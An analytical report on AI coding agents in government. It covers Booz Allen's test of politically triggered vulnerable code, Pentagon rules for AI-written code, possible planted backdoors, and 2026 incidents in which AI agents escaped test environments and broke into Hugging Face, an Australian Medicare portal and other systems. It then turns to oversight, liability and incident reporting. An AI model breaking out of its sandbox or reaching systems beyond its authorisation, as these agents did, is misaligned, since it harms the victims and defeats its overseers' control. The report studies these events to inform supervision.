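Booz Allen calls its findings a snapshot from a single experiment. The appendix counts 3,389 runs, but Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, or about 200 per model. If those were spread evenly over the 27 versions of the system prompt, each model would have had seven or eight runs per version. The main comparison may have had more, but Booz Allen gives no margin of error for its percentages.

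Some of the smaller changes could easily be noise. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an American open-weight model, with prompts that described users by demographic traits. A security scanner flagged 48 issues for the neutral prompt and between 34 and 71 for each persona, a range from 29% fewer to 48% more, but the study found no systematic pattern. The two experiments scored code differently, but this much variation makes it hard to draw conclusions from DeepSeek's 5%, MiniMax's 20% or Claude's improvement. Qwen's 130% is much harder to dismiss as noise. Booz Allen nonetheless announced in a press release that three of the four Chinese models had produced "significantly more vulnerable code".

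The comparison also needed a better control. If removing a phrase can change how secure the code is, adding one might do the same, whatever the phrase means. Booz Allen tested harmless additions, such as a mention of a local restaurant, but calculated its headline percentages by comparing the government prompt with a prompt that had no addition. And because the test included only one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, nobody can separate the effect of its being American from the effect of its other traits, such as being one of the strongest models on the market.

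The refusal results seem inconsistent. According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the China version of these tasks "in all cases" and complied with a matching version about Russia, but DeepSeek's refusal rate was 8%. Refusals also do less harm than hidden flaws, since the programmer notices them and can try another model.

No one seems to have published a direct replication. The closest study, by CrowdStrike, was larger, with 250 responses for each version of the prompt. When CrowdStrike told DeepSeek-R1 that it was coding for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share of code with severe flaws rose from 19% to 27.2%. That gap is only about 2.2 standard errors, and chance would produce one or two gaps that large among 120 altered prompts, so by itself it is weak evidence. But CrowdStrike also found significantly worse code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs, which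 makes chance a poor explanation. It also tested the phrase "based in the USA" and reports no such effect. The study therefore supports the idea that political context can change a model's code, but not the claim that Chinese models write worse code for Americans.

Fox News asked outside experts about Booz Allen's study, and they disagreed. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called the prompts unnatural, because a real official is unlikely to tell a coding tool that they work for the FBI, and he thought the evidence too thin to generalise about Chinese models. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but suspected that the difference is small in practice. He also pointed out that an agent may learn who its user is even if no prompt says so, because it reads the files it works on, and a licence notice at the top of a file often names the agency that owns it.

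Heim considered it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had built in these triggers on purpose. CrowdStrike reached a similar view of DeepSeek-R1, suspecting that training the model to follow the party line also taught it to associate certain words with something bad, and that it behaves worse when those words appear. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) likewise traces geopolitical bias to post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model responds, but it examines political answers, not code.

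Some accounts went well beyond the evidence. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, suggests in its headline that the flaws may be intentional, contrary to CrowdStrike's own judgment. The OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) includes an AI-generated summary that wrongly lists Kimi K2.5 among the models that got worse.

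Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and other technology services to the US government, and its report recommends that the government do more such evaluation. This is a good reason to want someone else to repeat the measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong. For now, the study is a strong reason to investigate Qwen3-Coder, but it provides little evidence about Chinese models as a group.

### The Pentagon's rules

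The Pentagon's rules for AI-written code work whether a flaw is malicious or accidental. Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (DoW, 2026), contains these rules. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Department of War's chief information officer signed the instruction on 31 August and that it took effect on 8 September. The policy calls software "a strategic asset" and encourages the armed services to build it with AI.

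| Subject | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the code | AI-written code is "unverified input" and needs the same or similar review and testing as hand-written code | Ordinary review misses many flaws |
| Human approval | A person must approve AI-written changes to security- or safety-critical functions | The approver may not understand the change |
| Records | Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software | Volunteers who write open-source components keep no such records |
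| Secrecy | Non-public code may go only into AI tools that the department has approved and that run on its own systems | This protects the code from leaks, not from flaws |

Suppliers must also promise not to train public models on government data, and must let officials audit how people use the tools. Developers remain fully accountable for code they generate with AI. The instruction does not apply to research and prototype software until that software moves into acquisition or operational use.

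The records would be most useful if someone discovered that a model had been compromised, because the department could then find the systems that model had worked on instead of inspecting all of them. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a Pentagon guide, describes how a draft of the instruction introduced an "AI Bill of Materials" covering models and their training data. The final text calls for a simpler record, which goes into the same evidence package as the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components.

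A well-known weakness of component lists is that they don't show who controls the components. Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* uses the example of XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor spent years earning the project's trust, gained the power to approve changes, and then planted a backdoor. Automated security tools missed it, and the bill of materials would have shown only a familiar component. To address this, Instruction 8430.01 requires officials to look at who runs an open-source project and whether an adversary could own, fund or control it.

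GovCIO's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* reports a manager's estimate that teams at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren reject about 70% of AI-generated code before production. If that estimate is right, the teams' standards are reassuring, but reviewing code that they then reject uses up much of the time that agents save.

### Can review keep pace?

Sandelin, who works on AI at a NATO agency, argues that a defence ministry cannot keep AI-written code out of its systems by banning it. Such code has no watermark, so nobody can reliably tell by reading a finished function whether a person or a model wrote it. It also arrives through suppliers. A command system bought from a contractor runs on Linux and hundreds of open-source packages, whose maintainers use Claude Code or GitHub Copilot without recording which lines the model wrote. If a ministry bans the tools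 for its own programmers, those who ignore the ban will finish more work and get the promotions, and the ministry will no longer know what they are doing.

A ministry probably can't tell by inspecting a program whether an agent wrote it, but it can control which tools people install on its own machines. It can also give them an approved agent, which removes most of the temptation to use a forbidden one. Instruction 8430.01 takes roughly this approach.

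Sandelin is just as doubtful about human review. He cites a study in which 30 professional developers examined a web application with seven known vulnerabilities. On average they found a third of the vulnerabilities; no one found all seven, and one in five found none. He also reports that telling reviewers to focus on security improves detection eightfold. That can't apply to the one-third average, since it would mean finding more than 100% of the flaws. But the advice takes almost no effort to follow, and the Pentagon's instruction now requires an explicit security check.

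More reviewers help only if they miss different flaws. If each of three reviewers finds a third of the flaws at random, together they find about 70%. Three copies of the same model may all miss the same flaws, so Sandelin recommends that a different model check the code. He warns that most coding tools run on only three or four underlying models whose training data overlaps, so even this may help less than a ministry hopes.

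Agents produce more code for people to check. Sandelin cites a large company whose AI-assisted teams worked four times as fast and shipped code with ten times as many security findings, or 2.5 times as many for the same amount of work. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, about a third of changes went through the whole process without human review. Instruction 8430.01 could allow a change to a web page's colours to skip human review, but not a change to the login system.

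*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to keep control. One of its authors, a software-engineering professor, spent 12 weeks using agents to build a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. The agents wrote 420,000 lines of production code, an average of 5,000 a day. At 500 lines an hour, just reading it would have taken him ten hours a day, including weekends.

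He focused on recurring failures instead. When the agents kept making the same kind of mistake, he redesigned the system to prevent it or added an automatic check to catch it. Davis and colleagues call this "governance conversion". By the end, the project had nearly three lines of tests, checks, documentation and agent tooling for every line of production code. An organisation that works this way still needs someone who can recognise which failures matter, even though nobody has to read every line.

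The case involved one expert with 16 years' experience, who helped to analyse his own work, and a new system with no old code to protect. An agency with ordinary staff and a 30-year-old payroll system would probably find the method harder to use. The method also depends on visible failures. It suits ordinary errors, which tend to recur and show up in tests, but a backdoor that waits for a trigger may cause no failure until an attacker uses it. Where one such flaw could be disastrous, governments still need people to read the critical parts of the code, and they need to limit what the program can do in case those readers miss something.

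### Banning models by country

If a government can't reliably find a planted flaw, it may prefer to avoid suppliers who might plant one. Booz Allen wants the United States to use its existing supply-chain powers to block Chinese models by default from government and critical infrastructure. The Pentagon and some other agencies already ban them on their own systems. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that two Republican House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, proposed a wider ban on 20 November 2026. It would also cover federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Senator Tom Cotton told Fox News that the government should not buy software from any company that uses Chinese coding tools.

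Some of these proposals would be much easier to enforce than others. An agency can keep a model off its own network. It can also require contractors to declare which models they use, though it would have to rely largely on their records. To enforce Cotton's version, the government would need to know how a company writes all its software, including products it sells to other customers.

Officials would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. The House investigation found that the American company behind Cursor had built its flagship model on a base model from Moonshot, a Chinese company. A contractor's programmers may know the product's brand name but not the origin of its base model.

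The main objection is that a model's country is a poor guide to the quality of its code. In Booz Allen's own test, a Chinese model wrote the safest code, and results varied widely among the four Chinese models. CrowdStrike found that newer models tend to write safer code than older ones, and that reasoning models tend to write safer code than other models of the same size. An agency that wants fewer flaws would do better to test each model on the agency's own kind of work, as CrowdStrike recommends, and should test American models in the same way.

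Origin also matters because of the risk of planted flaws. A test can measure ordinary errors, but it may never hit the trigger for a planted flaw, and Beijing has more power over Alibaba than over Anthropic. A ban on Chinese models in weapons or power-grid software is therefore defensible as a precaution, even if the models do well in every test. This argument doesn't depend on Chinese code being worse, and Booz Allen weakens it by relying on evidence that it is.

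Banning Chinese models does not fully protect an agency from poisoned updates, because one could also come from an American supplier, as the Pentagon argued about Anthropic. The agency still has to check updates from the suppliers it trusts.

Booz Allen compares the danger to that of Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which the United States is still removing at a cost of billions of dollars. The comparison is only partly apt, because a finished program can run without the model that wrote it, while a phone network continues to depend on its equipment maker. But the code is harder to remove than the equipment, because without records nobody knows where it is.

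A broad ban would also deprive companies of Chinese open-weight models, which they choose because the models are cheap and good enough. The House investigation concluded that the United States lacks open-weight models that match them on price and performance. Olejnik opposes a ban and would rather see American and European companies release better open models. Booz Allen wants both a ban and cheaper American models.

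Garbarino and Moolenaar will not be able to push their plan through as chairs, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and take over the committees in January.

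## Who supervises working agents and answers for them?

Code review can catch flaws in an agent's code, but it does not show what the agent did to other people's computers while working. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had escaped test environments or entered systems without permission. In two of these cases, the published dates show who noticed, who could stop the agents, and how long the victim waited for an explanation.

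### Hugging Face in July

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days later.

OpenAI investigated its own agents and published a technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research published outside accounts the same day, but METR described its investigation as brief. OpenAI also decided which work to stop or delay. It shut down an unreleased prototype that had taken part, according to Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking*, an advisory by the law firm Alston & Bird. It paused reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and delayed its largest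 planned training run until 28 August.

### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending bypassed blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and reached non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records and that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", but the disclosure of the incident went much worse.

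| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | Agent gains access | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 93 |
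| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry | 110 |

Most of these dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* lists the dates in order. For up to 55 days, nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the access. OpenAI then knew about it for 29 days before Australia did. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He apologised and said that OpenAI now tells affected organisations even when it has only partial information.

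The government lost some time too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The agency's security chief gave other executives an early warning on 14 September, and staff confirmed the flaw the next day. In all, nine days passed before the news reached the officials who coordinate Australia's response to serious cyber incidents.

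Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the June breach only because the Hugging Face attack, noticed in July, had prompted it to search its old records.

### What the companies can see

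The company running the agents has the best records and the quickest way to stop them. OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's claim that this let OpenAI alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. That is far faster than 84 days, but it is only one case and the figure comes from OpenAI.

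Searching old records is much slower. In October OpenAI was using about 7,000 dedicated graphics chips to search roughly 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, a month of searching costs more than $15 million, so few regulators could repeat the work even if OpenAI handed over all the data. By October OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

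Anthropic's disclosures were similarly delayed. At the end of July, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, starting in April. On 6 October it told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases. Two days later it told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and the rest in August. The State Department processed none of them, but the first had gone unreported for about five months.

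A company also has reasons to search for incidents less thoroughly than an outsider would, because each one it finds may lead to a lawsuit, a subpoena or a pause in training.

### Supervisors from outside

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who would work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could improve on METR's brief investigation because they would already be there when something went wrong. Their value depends mostly on whether they can read the raw logs, publish findings the company dislikes, and notify victims directly. If the company can end the arrangement at will, they have less independence than a bank compliance officer whose veto nobody can override.

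Outside testers make mistakes too, so someone has to supervise them as well. Meta blamed one of its incidents on Irregular, a company it uses for security evaluations, which had accidentally given a model access to the internet.

The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026, when it could begin enforcing the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a model's provider, test the model, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers are better suited to keeping a dangerous model from European customers than to handling an incident that unfolds within hours. The Commission cannot halt an agent that is already inside someone's server.

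The model that got into the Medicare portal was also unreleased. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exemption covers an agent in training that reaches the live internet.

American states have concentrated on audits. Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028. California's registry of auditors should make it easier to see who does this work, but it does not by itself give auditors access to a company's logs. Under their voluntary September accord, the companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that an independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they comply.

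The United Arab Emirates keeps its own records of what its federal government's agents do. According to McMullen, in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, every agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning so that people and other AI systems can audit them. McMullen runs a company that sells controls for agents, so she has an interest in promoting the idea, but her main argument seems right. A government investigating an incident needs its own records, not just the supplier's account.

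| Form of supervision | Who holds the records | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Company monitoring | The company | The company can halt a run at once |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, which decides what they see | None unless the company grants it |
| European Commission | The provider, which must answer the Commission's requests | Can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer, for auditors to examine | An audit comes too late to stop a run |
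| California's registry | Covers auditors, not agents | None |
| UAE control tower | The government, for its own agents | The government can withdraw its own agents |

None of the outside arrangements would have helped Services Australia much on 19 June. Even a control tower logs only the agents a government runs, and this one came from OpenAI, a company in San Francisco. The agency had its own server logs, which it used in September to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted. Hugging Face noticed its attacker within days. For a government worried about other people's agents, good monitoring of its own systems is probably more useful than any audit of the companies, and it also works against hostile agents.

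### Did anyone intend the break-in?

A person who did what these agents did would expect to be charged with a crime. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

The obvious charge would be under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which covers access to a computer "without authorization" or beyond what the owner has authorised. But Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in, and in the Medicare case nobody at the company appears to have known about the break-in for weeks. Leonard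 Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, said he would not use the Act as it stands for these hacks.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees. He thinks only the first company to suffer such an incident could plausibly claim not to have known its agents might do this. If he is right, OpenAI could still claim ignorance about the Medicare portal in June, before any of these incidents had come to light, but that claim would be very weak for the later hack in New South Wales.

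I am not persuaded that this is enough for a criminal conviction. Knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from knowing that this one is doing so now, and the Act seems to require something closer to the second. Kajunju's point much better supports a claim of carelessness. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, made that kind of argument to the Los Angeles Times (*AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, 2026). He compared the companies to a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could.

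Courts also have not settled who "accesses" a computer when an agent does the work. In March 2026, a federal court barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to shop on Amazon for customers. On 5 August, an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the hacking law, because the customer, not the tool, accessed the site. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the answer may depend on whether the customer's own device or the AI service contacts the website. The bank's programmer, who runs Claude Code on the bank's machine, seems similar to Perplexity's customer. An agent in OpenAI's internal tests has no customer, so the same reasoning would suggest that OpenAI accessed the computer, but a prosecutor would still have to prove what someone at OpenAI knew.

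Prosecutors do not seem eager to charge a developer over an accident during testing. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a task force that will write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the task force's founding memo stresses misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The memo also mentions corporate actors, which leaves room for a case against a developer, but its drafters were plainly not thinking mainly of testing accidents.

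### Lawsuits and the FTC

A victim can sue without proving a crime. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* explains that most civil cases would depend on proving negligence, meaning that a company failed to take precautions against harm it could have foreseen. Each publicised incident makes the next easier to foresee. The developer is the likeliest defendant, but a victim might also sue the company that deployed the agent, and customers whose data leaked might sue the victim. A bank that gives an agent broad permissions could therefore be sued alongside the agent's developer, with each blaming the other.

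A claim for breach of contract may be a quicker route because it can avoid the argument about intent, but it works only where the victim has a contract with whoever ran the agent. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler discusses a test by the UK's AISI in which agent activity reportedly violated GitHub's terms. No agent had escaped, because AISI had deliberately switched on internet access.

These routes also need someone willing to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue, although he worries about attacks by agents whose makers are not accountable. Nvidia, a much larger AI company, confirmed in September that it was buying Hugging Face. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for an exemption from liability, which he opposed.

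The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices without a private plaintiff, and it has used that power against companies that failed to protect consumers' data. An official confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others on 30 September, though the FTC had taken early steps before the Hugging Face attack became known. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents* reports that the agency also planned to compel testimony from METR. In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

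FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson treats an agent as a tool, which avoids the question of what it intended. At a Reuters event, he argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. That argument is sensible for instructed acts, but OpenAI did not tell its agents to enter a Medicare server. The FTC would more likely have to show that the company's safeguards were unreasonably weak or that it had misled people about them. It would also have to connect that conduct to consumers, which is harder when the victims are an AI company and a foreign government.

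### Reporting as a national-security duty

On 9 October, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must report and fix such incidents. The force called this a national-security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to an Axios report cited in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The force named no penalty for companies that fail to report. A week later, its head, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

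The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to recommend how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. For now, a company that ignores a "mandatory" requirement mostly risks angering officials. That risk matters somewhat to companies that sell to the government, but it would be an unreliable deterrent if a company thought an incident would never become known.

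Treating agents as a matter of national security could still improve supervision. The Medicare email would probably have been handled faster if it had gone to a staffed security centre instead of a public inbox. Security agencies also have useful expertise. The Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency, contacted OpenAI the day after it learned of the breach and helped arrange a call with the company's security team in San Francisco. A confidential channel would also let a company report an unfixed flaw in detail without showing attackers how to exploit it.

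The reports would be better sent to an independent agency with no contracts to award. The official building the American reporting system is Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who called Anthropic hostile in a March memo. Anthropic would be reporting its worst failures to a department that it is fighting in court and that might use the reports to justify excluding it. Other suppliers could reasonably worry that their reports would be used the same way. Ferguson, who chairs the agency investigating the companies, is also one of the four leaders of the force that wants their candid cooperation.

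Secrecy is the larger danger. On 18 September, Services Australia's security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". A briefing for the minister that day called the incident "classified" but "low impact", and flagged it as sensitive partly because of media interest. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so publicity could not have helped an attacker use that flaw there. Officials seem to have wanted to control the announcement, and treating such breaches as national-security matters would give them a much better excuse to do so.

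Classification could also put some agents beyond the reach of outside supervisors. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it would not restrain a government that kept a set of agents for its intelligence service. Secrecy would also weaken liability. Victims can argue that a break-in was foreseeable by pointing to earlier ones, and a company whose earlier incidents stayed secret could much more easily claim that it had no reason to expect another.

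Supervisors can get most of the benefit of confidentiality even if it is temporary. Mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering and OpenAI says it would welcome, could require a private report within a day or two and a public one by a fixed date. In September, OpenAI reportedly gave itself six business days to publish incidents that were ready for disclosure and 12 to publish those that needed a little more investigation. If the longer limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to disclose the Medicare breach publicly by 28 August, almost two weeks before it sent its email.

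## What can countries without a leading AI company do?

Australia could question OpenAI about the Medicare breach, but it has no say over what OpenAI trains next. Most governments are in the same position with every company that makes a leading agent. They still have five main ways to reduce how much of their own software work depends on those companies.

| Option | Development | Execution | Oversight |
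|---|---|---|---|
| Host open-weight models | Can adapt its copy, but has no say over the next version | Strong on its own machines, weaker on rented ones | Can keep every log and test the weights directly |
| Build a national or shared model | Decides what to train and release | Same as hosting | Can also inspect the training |
| Bargain for guaranteed access | Little, unless the deal covers future models | Depends on whether a copy runs inside the country | Whatever the deal allows |
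| Keep several suppliers | None | Can move work elsewhere, but cannot keep a given model running | Its own records |
| Keep engineers who can work without agents | None | Can carry on when the agents stop | Has people who can judge the code |

### How far behind are the open models?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index. In October 2025 it had estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points. Open models were therefore roughly keeping pace with closed ones, but not catching up.

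The lag seems to be longer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* puts it at four to seven months. On 70 tasks that each test a narrow skill, GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open models may be further behind on long tasks, but AISI has few simulated networks and treats this result as weaker evidence.

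AISI found that the gap between open-weight and frontier models had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. The narrowing may not have lasted, because Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding of 6 to 7 months on a separate cyber index. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers also found a large gap on offensive cyber tasks when they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, although it beat GLM-5.2.

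Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes a broader Intelligence Index. It revises the tests often, so only scores from the same version are comparable. Each row here uses a single version.

| 2026 | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 |
| Mid-June | Claude Fable 5, 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, 44 | 16 |
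| July | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 46 | 12 |

The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and Xiaomi cited the September score for its own open model. Some of the swings come from changes to the tests. Between April and June, a new version of the index widened the gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 from 6 points to 12, though neither model had changed. Other swings come from new models, such as Kimi K3 in July. A government that chose its fallback from the July scores would have been too optimistic by September. By November the index had changed again, and Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked the closed Claude Fable 5.2 first.

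Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private tests that companies can't train towards, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may run the open models badly. If the factor of two is right, Epoch's four-month gap could be seven or eight months.

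### What a few months cost

A lag in months shows only how recently a closed model was as good as today's open one. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, matching a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier, but by then the closed leader had reached 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI*). When the leaders have just made a large jump, a follower can be a few months behind and still be much less capable.

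Epoch's 8 points can be turned into a rough estimate of lost work. By the rule of thumb that Naam reports, five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so 8 points are 1.6 doublings, or a factor of about three. Suppose the leading agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and the open one has a horizon of 4. METR's curve, with the β of 0.6 that fits Opus 4.6, then gives these chances of success:

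| Task length for a person | Leading agent | Open agent | Leading agent, five in a row | Open agent, five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% | 70% | 36% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 40% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 20% | 0.4% | 0.03% |

The open agent does respectably on a single task, but the leading agent is more than five times as likely to finish a project of five day-long tasks when nobody corrects mistakes along the way. This estimate assumes that failures are independent, which they often aren't. Even so, a gap in performance on single tasks widens when agents have to do many in sequence.

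The open model, GLM-5.2, is cheaper at the developers' advertised prices. AISI estimates that tasks both models always solved cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6 at those prices. Real costs may differ because AISI ran GLM-5.2 through other providers. On an 8-hour task, two attempts by GLM-5.2 would succeed at least once 64% of the time, compared with 56% for one attempt by Opus 4.6, and would cost about a fifth less at advertised prices. Repeated attempts only help if someone can cheaply tell a success from a failure and the open model can sometimes solve the task.

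Some jobs don't need the best model. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. A country that cannot get the newest American model still has to defend itself against anyone who can spend that much, but it can at least give its own defenders GLM-5.3.

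### Downloading a model is the easy part

Open weights would have protected foreign users from the US order of June 2026, because nobody can recall or change a copy that a ministry has already downloaded. Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) argues that the order showed governments why advisers had been urging them to develop their own AI tools.

Rafal Rohozinski's essay *Sovereignty by download*, published the same month, objects that hosting a model is not owning it. This seems right for software agents, most obviously because the ministry can't produce the next version. If it keeps the same model for a year while the leaders' horizons double every four months, theirs will grow eightfold relative to its own.

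The ministry also needs somewhere to run the model. To serve hundreds of programmers, it needs racks of specialised chips, a reliable power supply and staff to keep the system running. Enthusiasts can run a model surprisingly cheaply, but slowly. Willison (2025) describes a developer who ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), on two Apple desktop computers. It produced about 15 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. At that speed, if a bug fix takes 200 model calls with replies of 500 tokens each, generating the replies would take almost two hours for one programmer.

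Renting machines is easier, but a country that does so can lose much of the control it had gained. Prospect cites a Canadian study which found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company control 85% of cloud capacity in Canada and close to 70% in most countries. If a Canadian agency runs a French model on Amazon's machines, the US government has power over Amazon even though it has none over the model.

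A ministry must also maintain the harness and keep fixing its security holes. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored coding agents as pairs of a model and a harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 80, Fable 5 in Claude Code at 77 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in Opencode at 69. The scores don't separate the model's contribution from the harness's, so a ministry that swaps in an open model has to test the pair it will use.

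### The strongest open models are mostly Chinese

In Epoch's table from spring 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8. The OpenAI model was more than eight months older, so the scores aren't a fair comparison of the two companies, but they roughly reflect the options a ministry would have had that spring. Prospect expects sovereign AI, at least for now, to be built mostly on Chinese code.

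A country is less exposed to a cut-off if it runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines than if it uses an American model through an endpoint. Beijing cannot switch the model off, and if the machines have no outside connection, the model can't send data to China. The remaining danger is in the code it writes, and security tests of Chinese models have neither proved deliberate flaws nor ruled them out. Some Western companies have accepted the risk. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July.

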